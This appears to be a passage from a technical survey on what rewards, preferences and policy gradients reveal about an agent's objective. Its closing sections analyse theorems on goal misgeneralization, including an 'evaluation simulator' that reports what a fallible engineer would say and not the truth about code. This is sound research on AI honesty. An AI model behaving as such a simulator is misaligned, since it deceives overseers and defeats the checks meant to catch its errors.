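Learning from returns also takes more data. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study a learner with a fixed set of episodes, each H steps long. Every step earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner sees only a noisy total for each episode. To get within ε of the best policy, it needs on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes in the worst case, so doubling the episode length multiplies the number by 16. Their worst case has deterministic transitions and only two actions, which shows that the extra data is needed because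 H rewards are compressed into one number. The learner can need far more data if the outcome is not a sum. When an episode counts as a success only if every step succeeds, it may need around 2^H episodes, or about a million for 20 steps, because it cannot tell from a failure which step went wrong.

Language models that learn to reason are often rewarded only for a correct final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that such a reward carries no direct information about which steps were useful. Some methods calculate per-step labels from final outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the advantage function of any policy can serve as such a label without changing which policy is best, while action values can lead to worse results. These labels may make learning easier, but they add no information about the original reward beyond what the outcomes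 provide.

### Comparisons by an imperfect judge

In many cases nobody assigns a number at all, and a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. The standard model assumes that people prefer the one with the higher return, but make mistakes when the two are close. A judge prefers fragment 2 to fragment 1 with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the fragments and β plays the same role as for a softmax-rational agent. Dividing through by exp(βG₂) shows that the probability depends only on the difference G₂ − G₁.

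Theorem 3.8 covers comparisons between fragments of any length, including a single transition compared with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If the judge prefers the transition with probability p, its reward is log(p / (1 − p)) / β. In the two-step example, with β = 2, the second step's reward is about 1 if the judge prefers it to the empty fragment 88% of the time, and 0 if the judge prefers it half the time. Ideal comparisons of this sort determine the reward for every possible transition, so they contain as much information as a full record of rewards and more than exact episode returns.

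People rarely compare a step with nothing, though. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that, without discounting, comparisons between fragments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, because it raises both returns by the same amount. But if an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 to every reward makes it gain 1 per step, so it should avoid the goal for as long as it can. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their own experiments. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the learned reward functions led to near-optimal behaviour more often after 50 artificial comparisons were added to address the problem.

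When the comparisons are between whole trajectories, they determine the differences between returns but not the returns themselves. By Theorem 3.9, they leave undetermined the rewards on unreachable transitions and any shaping for which Φ has the same value in every starting state. For instance, a bonus of 5 on the first step of every episode would change the exact returns but not the comparisons. No policy can affect this bonus, so it makes no difference to what the agent should do.

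The discount factor, γ, can also be missing from the data. If each fragment is a single step, γ doesn't enter the comparison, so the trainer has to supply it from outside the data. Knox and colleagues point out that developers usually fine-tune language models on human preferences in this single-step form, treating a whole response as one step.

### Why a perfect judge reveals less

A judge who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does. A known preference probability gives an equation for the difference between two returns, whereas an error-free preference gives only an inequality. Similarly, a softmax-rational agent reveals more than an optimal one.

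Knox and colleagues illustrate the loss with a choice between a safe action, which earns 0, and a gamble, which has an even chance of winning r or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if r = 11 and −0.5 if r = 9, so the best action differs. In both cases, a perfect judge of outcomes always ranks winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing, so its rankings cannot distinguish them. A noisy judge with β = 0.1 would prefer winning to the safe result about 75% of the time if r = 11 and 71% if r = 9, which is enough to tell the cases apart.

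By Theorem 3.10, a flawless ranking of fragments always leaves open the scale of the rewards and the values of any impossible transitions. Whether it leaves anything else open depends on the environment. Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ. Doing the first twice returns as much as doing the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio between their rewards. At the other extreme, if the first move earns a positive reward and every later move earns 0, any positive value for the first move produces the same ranking. A change to the rewards of possible transitions can leave the ranking unchanged only if it preserves their order and keeps zero rewards at zero.

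Skalse and colleagues only partly characterise what flawless rankings of whole trajectories leave open about the reward. Theorem 3.11 shows that these rankings stay the same when the reward is scaled, shaped with a Φ that is equal at every start state, or changed on unreachable transitions. Other changes may also preserve the rankings.

The judge can supply the missing information by ranking lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. If the judge prefers the gamble itself to the safe action, then r is more than 10. Theorem 3.12 shows that rankings of all lotteries leave open only the three changes listed in Theorem 3.11. It relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic result that consistent choices between gambles determine a person's utilities except for their zero point and unit.

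The table brings these results together, with optimal behaviour added for contrast. It assumes unlimited data and that some trajectories earn more than others.

| Feedback | Reward of 0 everywhere | Positive scaling | Potential shaping | S′-redistribution | Transitions without data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of an optimal agent | Usually open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Reward for every transition | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled | Open |
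| Exact return of every episode | Settled | Settled | Open if Φ is 0 at every start | Settled | Open |
| Noisy comparisons, fragments of any length | Settled | Settled, given β | Settled | Settled | Open |
| Noisy comparisons, whole trajectories | Settled | Settled, given β | Open if Φ is equal at every start | Settled | Open |
| Rankings of lotteries | Settled | Open | Open if Φ is equal at every start | Settled | Open |
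| Noiseless rankings, fragments | Settled | Open | Open only if no ranking changes | Open only if no ranking changes | Open |
| Noiseless rankings, whole trajectories | Settled | Open | Open at least if Φ is equal at every start | Unresolved in general | Open |

Most of these gaps don't matter for choosing an optimal policy in the same environment. The exception is the gap left by noiseless rankings, as the gamble shows. Missing transitions matter most when the agent moves to a new environment, and no kind of feedback helps with these transitions.

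### Reachable transitions that the agent never samples

The last column is larger in practice than the theorems imply. In the theorems, a transition counts as reachable if any possible trajectory from a starting state includes it, however unlikely that trajectory is. But real agents collect their own data and mostly see the states their current policy visits.

Suppose an agent starts in cell 10 of a 20-cell corridor, with the coin in cell 19. Before training, it steps left or right at random and reaches cell 0 before the coin in about 47% of episodes. Once it has learned to step right 99% of the time, that chance falls to roughly 1 in 10²⁰. Cell 0 is still reachable, so its rewards count as settled up to shaping under Theorem 3.7. But if someone put a prize there after this training, it would almost certainly never appear in the record.

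The theory of learning from fixed data measures this problem by dividing how often the policy of interest takes each action in each state by how often the policy that collected the data did, then taking the largest ratio. Jia and colleagues estimate per-step rewards from episode totals and bound the error in the predicted return of any policy. Their bound grows with the square root of the largest ratio, so it is ten times as large when that ratio is 100 as when it is 1. If the policy takes an action that the data never include, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

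An agent that chooses its own data can also make the problem worse. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting a reward model to the returns so far, then using it to explore, can fail no matter how many episodes the agent runs. A wrong model may keep the agent in places where it gathers no data that would correct the model. The paper's algorithm instead fits rewards and values together and favours optimistic explanations of the data, which sends the agent to places that might turn out to be good. But even with optimism, some problems with just two steps and known transitions take a number of episodes exponential in the number of reward parameters to learn from returns, while the same problems are easy with per-step rewards.

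Assuming unlimited data also hides how little information the noise in a judge's choices can provide. If the judge of the gamble has β = 1 instead of 0.1, mistakes are rare: the judge would prefer the safe result to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons for r = 11, and about once in 8,000 for r = 9. The two cases are still distinguishable in theory, but telling which action is better would take tens of thousands of comparisons.

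### When the reward comes from a model or a fallible grader

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, uses a learned reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The training reward is the reward model's score, perhaps combined with the penalty, and the trainer can compute that score exactly for any output. But the trainer has to infer what people wanted from their choices, much as an observer has to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour.

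People usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the zero level of a reward model is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. If we treat prompts as starting states, changing the zero level is a form of shaping in which Φ can differ between starting states. This doesn't affect which response is best for a prompt, but it does affect any rule about absolute scores. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) considers one such rule, which requires a model's average score to stay above a minimum. Adding a different number to the scores for each prompt could change whether the model meets this requirement without changing any preference. Requiring the model to beat a baseline model by some margin avoids this problem, but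 it is a different requirement.

The scale of the rewards can also become ambiguous. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that also have to learn how noisy the judgements of each response are. In these models, multiplying all rewards and noise levels by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged. The paper resolves this by collecting extra labels for how likely each response is to exceed each of two fixed quality thresholds. These labels settle both the scale and the zero level, but only for the kinds of prompts and responses that the data cover.

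A reward model's scores are guesses outside the range of comparisons it was trained on, and training pushes a language model toward outputs there if they score highly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that high accuracy on familiar comparisons does not guarantee good results from training on the reward model. Combining several reward models helps but does not remove every blind spot. More data of the same kind may not fix a reward model that is too simple to represent what people want.

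The assumption that people judge by return may also be wrong. Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The scrape gives the second clip a lower return, but most people would probably prefer it. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which is how far the actions in a clip fall short of optimal ones. They find that regret predicts real preferences in a grid-world delivery task better than return does.

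*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that if people judge by regret but the trainer's model assumes return, the learned reward function is equivalent to the optimal advantage function. In the corridor, this is the shaped function that only penalises steps to the left. Advantages leave shaping and S′-redistribution open, exactly as the behaviour of a softmax-rational agent does. The trainer therefore learns no more about the reward from people who rate the quality of decisions than an observer could learn by watching such an agent.

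Automatic graders make a different kind of mistake. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem also rewards solutions that reach the correct answer by faulty reasoning, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) discusses. Those rewards are part of the training reward, so collecting more reward values shows more precisely what the grader rewards, but not where that differs from what the trainer intended.

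Grading each step gives more detailed feedback, but the graders are usually learned models, which *VeriGate* describes as open to bias, poor calibration and exploitation. The feedback that provides the most information about the training reward may therefore be less faithful to the trainer's intentions. Still, in the experiments of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reward models trained on step-by-step labels were better at picking correct solutions out of 500 attempts than those trained on outcomes, regardless of the amount of training data.

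## What the gradient passes on to the agent

Even when a trainer has a complete record of the rewards, the updates may use only part of it. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy-gradient methods, which update the agent's parameters using a formula. The reward enters this formula in only one place, so the formula shows which features of the reward can affect the agent.

### From rewards to updates

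Let w be the agent's parameters and J its expected return. J is the sum of P(τ)G(τ) over all possible episodes τ, where P(τ) is the probability of the episode and G(τ) is its return. A policy-gradient method estimates the gradient ∇J, which is how fast J changes with each parameter, and moves w a small step in that direction.

The parameters affect how likely each episode is but not how much it returns, so ∇J is the sum of ∇P(τ)G(τ). The gradient of log P is ∇P/P, so we can replace ∇P with P∇log P. This turns the sum into an average over episodes that the agent itself generates:

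∇J = E[G(τ) ∇log P(τ)].

An episode's probability is the probability of its starting state times the probabilities of all its actions and next states. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which only the action terms depend on w. The trainer therefore doesn't need to know the transition probabilities:

∇J = E[G(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

Here the whole return multiplies every action's term, including rewards that came before the action. But the action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so

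Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0.

Any multiplier that does not depend on the action thus averages out to zero. Earlier rewards are of this kind, so we can drop them. The remaining rewards have an average of γᵗQ(sₜ, aₜ), from which we can subtract γᵗV(sₜ) for the same reason. The result is

∇J = E[Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

The reward now appears only in the advantage A, a number that multiplies the gradient for an action the agent took. The action becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists several other quantities that could multiply the gradient, such as the total reward, but the advantage gives almost the least noise.

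The simplest case is a tabular softmax policy. It has a separate parameter w(s, a) for each state-action pair and picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(w(s, a)). *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls this form "complete" because it can represent any policy. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the gradient for each parameter is d(s)π(a|s)A(s, a), where d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted more.

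### Rewards that give the same advantages

Skalse and colleagues prove in a lemma that, for any policy, two reward functions give the same advantages exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The "if" direction holds because shaping with a function Φ lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, stays the same, and S′-redistribution changes neither Q nor V.

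For the other direction, suppose that R₁ and R₂ give the same advantages, and let Φ(s) = V₁(s) − V₂(s). Since Q = V + A, the difference Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a) is also Φ(s), whatever the action. The Bellman equation states that Q(s, a) equals the expected reward r(s, a) plus γE[V(s′)]. Subtracting this equation for R₂ from the one for R₁ gives

Φ(s) = r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)],

which rearranges to r₂(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). So R₂ has the same expected rewards as R₁ shaped with Φ, and any difference that remains must be S′-redistribution.

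Because this condition does not involve the policy, two reward functions that give the same advantages for one policy give the same advantages for every policy. Suppose two agents start with the same parameters, and each is trained with exact updates on a different one of these reward functions. They have the same parameters after the first step, so they have the same advantages for the second step, and so on throughout training.

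An observer who knows β faces this ambiguity with a softmax-rational agent, because the observer can infer the agent's optimal advantages from its action probabilities but nothing more about the reward. Exact updates of a tabular softmax policy likewise depend on the reward only through advantages.

We can check this with the example of two states and two buttons, where one reward function favoured particular buttons and the other favoured state B. Suppose a new agent presses both buttons with equal probability, with γ = 0.5 as before. Under the first reward function, the average immediate reward is −0.916 in both states, so each state has a value of −0.916/(1 − 0.5) = −1.832. Under the second, the value of A is again −1.832, but the value of B is 0.168.

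| State and button | Q, first reward | Q, second reward | Advantage, either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −2.525 | −2.525 | −0.693 |
| A, switch | −1.139 | −1.139 | +0.693 |
| B, stay | −1.139 | 0.861 | +0.693 |
| B, switch | −2.525 | −0.525 | −0.693 |

The two reward functions can be told apart from the trainer's record as soon as the agent presses a button in B, but never from the exact updates. Both runs produce an agent that presses "switch" in A and "stay" in B. If someone then swaps the buttons' effects, both agents end up in A and remain there, even the one whose trainer gave more reward in B for either button.

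### How real training departs from the exact result

Part of this result also holds for neural networks. Two reward functions that give the same advantages have the same exact policy gradient, however the parameters produce the policy. But when states share parameters, reward functions with different advantages can also give the same gradient. Suppose a single parameter controls how often the agent presses "switch" in both A and B, and episodes start equally often in each state. Under the equal-probability policy, the push towards "switch" in A cancels the push away from it in B, so the gradient is zero, as it would be if every reward were 0. Shared parameters also let an update from one state change what the agent does in another.

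Real updates are noisy, and the noise can depend on features of the reward that don't affect the average update. In the slippery cell of the corridor, a reward of 0 for both outcomes gives the same advantage as 5 for a success and −5 for a slip. But with the second reward function, a success produces a large update towards moving right, and a slip produces a large update away from it. Training runs with the two reward functions are likely to diverge in the first batch of episodes, and may settle on different behaviour if several behaviours are equally good.

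Many methods estimate the advantage with a critic, a learned approximation of V. After a single step, they can use r + γV(s′) − V(s) as the estimate. Schulman and colleagues point out that this estimate is the original reward shaped with Φ = V. It is right on average if the critic is exact, but otherwise it can bias the update, and shaping the training reward then affects that update.

If the critic starts at 0 in both states of the two-button example, the estimate is just the immediate reward. In state A, "switch" then earns 1.386 more than "stay" under the first reward function but only 0.386 more under the second, so the first update is about 3.6 times as strong under the first function. The gap closes as the critics improve. There would be no gap if the second run's critic started at 2 in state B, because the starting values would cancel the shaping. The trainer can also avoid this bias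 with any critic by using the whole observed return minus V(s), but that estimate is noisier.

The discount factor in the update also matters. Schulman and colleagues want to maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards but compute advantages with γ below 1 to reduce noise. With γ = 0.99, a reward that comes 500 steps after an action counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted value in that action's advantage. Even if the trainer recorded the late reward accurately, it has little effect on the update for the early action.

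How much the fine of 100 for stepping left in cell 3 of the corridor affects behaviour also depends on how long training lasts. The fine changes the advantages, so an agent trained with it learns to avoid that step faster than an agent trained without it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that, with exact updates and every state possible as a start, the shortfall from the optimal return shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. Both agents therefore approach always stepping right, and the fine makes less and less difference to their behaviour.

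A finished policy can also hold little information about what produced it. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that, when environments are drawn at random, a deterministic optimal policy contains n log m bits of information about its environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. With four states and two actions in each, that is 4 bits, or one per state.

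### What agents that store values keep

Some agents learn action values instead of a policy. In Q-learning, for example, the agent stores an estimate of Q∗(s, a) for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Such an agent retains more information about the reward than a policy-gradient agent, because action values determine the reward up to S′-redistribution. Given the transition probabilities, one can calculate the expected reward as Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

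After enough training on the two-button task, the stored value of "stay" in B would be −0.446 under the first reward function and 1.554 under the second. Half of each value comes from later steps, so the immediate rewards must be −0.446 − 0.5 × (−0.446) = −0.223 and 1.554 − 0.5 × 1.554 = 0.777, which match the actual rewards. Both agents pick the same buttons, so someone would have to read the stored values to recover these rewards.

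An accurate critic also learns the information about shaping that the policy loses, because V₁ − V₂ in the proof above was exactly the shaping function Φ. This information is lost if the trainer discards the critic after training. But when the critic and the policy share network layers, learning the critic's values may change the policy in ways that the equations for separate parameters don't capture.

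### Comparing answers within a group

Language models often learn without a critic. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If the rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a response with reward Rᵢ has advantage (Rᵢ − μ)/σ. The rewards (1, 0, 0, 1) have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are (1, −1, −1, 1). The rewards (10, 0, 0, 10) and (5, 4, 4, 5) give the same advantages.

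Normalising in this way removes both the level and the scale of the rewards, separately for each prompt. Losing the level rarely matters, since no choice of response can change it, but losing the scale can matter more. Suppose a trainer gives 10 points for a correct answer to a medical question and 1 point for a correct answer to a trivia question, because medical answers are more important. If two out of four answers to each question are correct, the advantages are the same for both questions. The trainer would have to express the difference another way, such as by including more medical questions.

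Some variants keep more of this information:

| How the method forms the advantage | Rewards (1, 0, 0, 1) | Rewards (10, 0, 0, 10) | Rewards (5, 4, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Subtract the mean only (Dr. GRPO) | ±0.5 | ±5 | ±0.5 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the mean (MaxRL) | ±1 | ±1 | ±0.11 |

If every response in a group gets the same reward, none of these methods makes an update. This is common with pass/fail rewards. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G responses is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of a Llama model over 64 attempts. With eight responses per group, 44% of groups would give no update. Larger groups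 reduce this share, but about 11% of the problems had success rates of exactly 0 or 1 and would give no update at any group size. Another variant, DAPO, discards unanimous groups and replaces them with newly sampled ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training optimises. Without the division, the average update for a prompt follows the gradient of its success rate p, so training raises the average success rate across prompts. In a large group of pass/fail rewards, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it makes the average update follow the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead. A small gain in p then counts about 2.3 times as much on a prompt with a 5% or 95% success rate as on one at 50%. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt, but they can favour different policies when getting better at one prompt makes the model worse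 at another.

Bay and Yearick tested this in a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each with its own parameter. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts was 99% with division by σ and 88% without it. The difference may be smaller in practice. With pass/fail rewards and up to 16 responses per group, σ lies between 0.24 and 0.5 in any group with both passes and failures, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two such groups by only about a factor of two. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that the division changed average scores in control tasks by at most 0.003 in all but one setting. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that, after 80 steps of training a billion-parameter model, differences between variants were about as large as those between random seeds. Neither paper rules out larger effects in longer runs.

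Dividing by each group's spread can do more harm when rewards are graded and noisy. GRPO gives four responses scored 0.501, 0.499, 0.499 and 0.501 the same advantages as if they had scored 1, 0, 0 and 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of reward noise, the minimum error in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. A natural remedy is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the spread of the whole batch, which also restores the relative scale of different prompts. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), where AI agents designed and tested training algorithms, one such method brought no gains on hard tasks.

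A trainer may also want a group of responses to be diverse. In a group of two, a bonus for being different goes equally to both responses and raises their mean by the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes the bonus completely, however large it is. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that in a group of K, a diversity bonus based on pairs of responses keeps (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its proper weight. This fraction is always less than half. In groups of four it is a third, so tripling the bonus would correct it.

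Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions, using a reward that encouraged a 9-billion-parameter language model to match the distribution of human answers. One part of the reward favoured popular answers, and the other penalised two responses for being the same. With two responses per question, GRPO cancelled the penalty and the model collapsed onto the majority answer. Its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. An alternative that credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward reduced the error to 0.08. Both methods used the same reward and differed only in how they computed advantages.

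### How many bits an episode provides

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman for Thinking Machines Lab, gives an upper bound on how much information about the reward function reaches the parameters. When an episode has a single reward at the end, its update is the gradient of the episode's log-probability multiplied by one advantage. Given the training so far, that gradient does not depend on the reward function, so all the update's information about the reward function comes through the advantage. The update can therefore provide no more bits about the reward function than the entropy of the advantage. If each episode either passes or fails, that is at most about 1 bit per episode, however large the model is.

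Thinking Machines Lab used this argument to predict how many parameters reinforcement learning needs. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains small additional matrices, whose size depends on a number called the rank. Training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, even the smallest LoRA, with rank 1, has about 3 million parameters. As predicted, it performed as well as training the whole model. *TinyLoRA* reports 91% accuracy on school mathematics problems after GRPO trained only 13 parameters of another model.

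The bound applies to policy gradients with one reward per episode. An agent that learns to predict its observations could get much more information from the same episode, though not necessarily about the reward. A pass/fail reward provides a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. The essay *bits per sample* measures its information by the entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the success rate. At a success rate of 1%, this is about 0.08 bits, while seeing the correct answer would provide −log₂ p, or about 6.6 bits.

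Reinforcement learning provides less information per token (a word or part of a word) than ordinary language-model training, and long episodes widen the gap. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that predicting the next token provides about 3 bits per token for most of training, while reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. It suggests that this may be why reinforcement learning makes models very skilled at the tasks it targets but improves them less elsewhere. Rewards for partial success could provide more bits, though the model might not be able to use them all.

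The number of bits a model receives in training does not measure how useful they are. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, which would be surprising if only the number of bits mattered. It proposes that most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task, while the reward is specific to the task being trained. A few bits are enough if the model is already close to solving the task, but not to learn a language from scratch.

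This explanation seems plausible, and it means much of what the trained model does must come from the model it started as. The reward reinforces some of the behaviours that this model already produces, but it doesn't distinguish between behaviours that always earn the same reward. If the coin is always at the end of the corridor, even a million episodes provide no information about whether the trainer is rewarding "reach the coin" or "reach the end".

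## What can be proved about behaviour outside the training situations

When two objectives earn the same reward in every training level, the rewards cannot determine which one the agent learns, so it may still learn the right one. The main theorems show only that training may produce an agent with the wrong objective, and that result depends on premises that can fail.

### How perfect training can produce the wrong goal

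*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem of how to train a model to report what it knows, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In ARC's example, a model predicts what cameras will show. If someone tampers with the cameras, the model may know about it even though the pictures look fine.

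Friedl and colleagues consider many versions of one environment, of which training covers only some. Moving the coin in the corridor, for example, gives a new version. An agent is "robustly capable" on a set of versions if it follows an optimal policy in each of them. Their argument needs three more definitions:

- Goal-environment ambiguity: two objectives have exactly the same optimal policies in every training version.
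- Substantial divergence: in some version, every policy that is optimal for the other objective does very badly on the training objective.
- Goal misgeneralization: the agent is robustly capable at the training objective in training, but in new versions it is robustly capable at a different objective and does very badly on the original one.

The last definition excludes agents that are merely confused by new surroundings. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace this distinction to Christiano, who in 2018 called incompetence in a new situation a benign failure and competent pursuit of an unintended objective a malign one.

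The training corridors do not distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the end". Moving the coin to the middle separates the two objectives only slightly, because an agent that starts on the left and heads for the end picks up the coin on its way. The difference is larger when the agent starts in cell 2 and the coin is in cell 0. An agent that heads for the coin reaches it in two steps, for a return of 0.9, while an agent that heads for the end never reaches it and gets 0.

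Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy, which includes the choice of reward, data and algorithm. Suppose the strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable on the training versions, and those versions are ambiguous between the training objective and a substantially divergent one. Then it may output an agent that misgeneralizes.

The proof constructs such an agent, one that understands the corridors perfectly and heads for the end in every version. Its behaviour in training is optimal for reaching the end and, because the training situations are ambiguous, also optimal for reaching the coin. Training may therefore output this agent, which fails when the coin is in cell 0.

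Ambiguity depends on which policies are optimal, not on the reward values, so the training versions can be ambiguous even if the trainer's record is enough to tell the two reward functions apart. More detailed reward data from the same versions can therefore prevent the lemma's conclusion only if the extra detail changes which agents training may output.

The result depends mostly on that premise about what training may produce. The premise also allows an agent that solves every training corridor and stands still in all others. The proof uses the second objective to show that an agent can fail outside training while still acting competently.

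### When the evaluator can be fooled

Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that judges whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer labels each piece, and the agent earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. If every label in training is right, an agent that says whether the code is correct earns the same reward on every training example as one that says what the engineer would say.

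Later the agent gets code with an error too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest agent answers "incorrect", but an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict answers "correct", even if it has spotted the error. Friedl and colleagues call this second agent an evaluation simulator. Its accuracy depends on how common such errors are. If 5% of the pieces contain them, 95% of its answers are still true, but if someone has written all the code to fool the engineer, all of its answers may be false.

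Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to this case. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in a version that training leaves out. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

In the corridor, the agent is rewarded for reaching the coin, which is what the trainer wants. Here, the reward is for matching the engineer's label, so the evaluation simulator has learned the training reward exactly and would keep earning full reward from the engineer. An honest agent would depart from the label when the engineer is wrong, so a trainer who wants honesty needs the agent to generalize in a way that the reward function would penalize.

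Theorem 5.1 gives a stronger result for an evaluator who already makes mistakes in training. If the mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the agent recognises a certain kind of overflow error, and the engineer misses it 80% of the time. Answering "correct" then earns 0.8 on average and answering "incorrect" earns 0.2, so an agent that maximises reward has to give the false answer. If the engineer misses the error only 40% of the time, "incorrect" earns 0.6, and the honest answer maximises reward. For the same reason, random slips don't make dishonesty the better strategy as long as the right verdict remains the most likely one.

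Calling the agent dishonest also requires knowing that it believes something else. Friedl and colleagues rely here on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that agents able to adapt to enough changes in their environment must have an accurate causal model of it. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision that does not affect the other variables the reward depends on. Answering a question about code fits this description, but walking through a corridor does not, because each step changes where the agent is. Lemma 1 does not need this restriction.

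### Do the premises hold?

A single training level with the coin to the agent's left is formally enough to remove the ambiguity between seeking the coin and heading for the end, because an agent that heads for the end is no longer optimal in every training level. But real agents are only approximately optimal. If one level in 10,000 has the coin on the left, an agent that ignores it loses at most about 0.01% of its average return, and training may never correct this behaviour.

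For the code checker, the examples that would separate the two objectives are exactly those the engineer gets wrong. The trainer can't include them with correct labels without a better way to check code. Better methods sometimes become available. Friedl and colleagues mention that astronomers could only infer Neptune's position until Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope in 1846. A new test suite might similarly expose errors that no engineer would see, but there will probably still be some questions that no available check can answer.

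The objectives may also never diverge in a situation that matters, since the definition requires only that they diverge in some version of the environment, which may never arise in practice. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that misgeneralization becomes less likely and less varied as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments, much as it does in humans. A simple game-playing agent may come to value keys over the chests they open, but any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake.

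This is a good argument against crude proxies, since broad training eliminates many of them. It is weaker against the evaluation simulator, which can also explain what the engineer wanted, so being able to describe the intended goal does not show which goal controls the agent's answers. Greater capability may make the two objectives diverge more often, because the agent can recognise more errors that the engineer can't.

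Finally, training may not be indifferent. Formally, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. The theorem is therefore partly about the developers' ignorance, and a strategy that counts as indifferent might produce an honest agent every time. Real learning algorithms favour some solutions over others. If developers knew that theirs favoured honesty strongly enough, the theorem would not apply. A bias towards simulating the evaluator, however, would make matters worse than the theorem implies.

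The paper's abstract omits this condition, stating that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. The theorem rules out a guarantee only for indifferent strategies, and it doesn't give the probability of misgeneralization. The lemma would hold whether one training run in a million misgeneralized or nearly all of them did. A trainer can't conclude from perfect results alone that the agent has the right goal, but the lemma doesn't imply that the agent probably has the wrong one. Estimating the chance of a wrong goal requires evidence about the learning algorithm.

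### An agent with a known goal and unknown beliefs

Friedl and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent has accurate beliefs and varies its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt instead assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise but not the world model it uses to maximise expected utility. The observer also sees the utility that results from each decision, and so has much more information than an observer in inverse reinforcement learning usually has.

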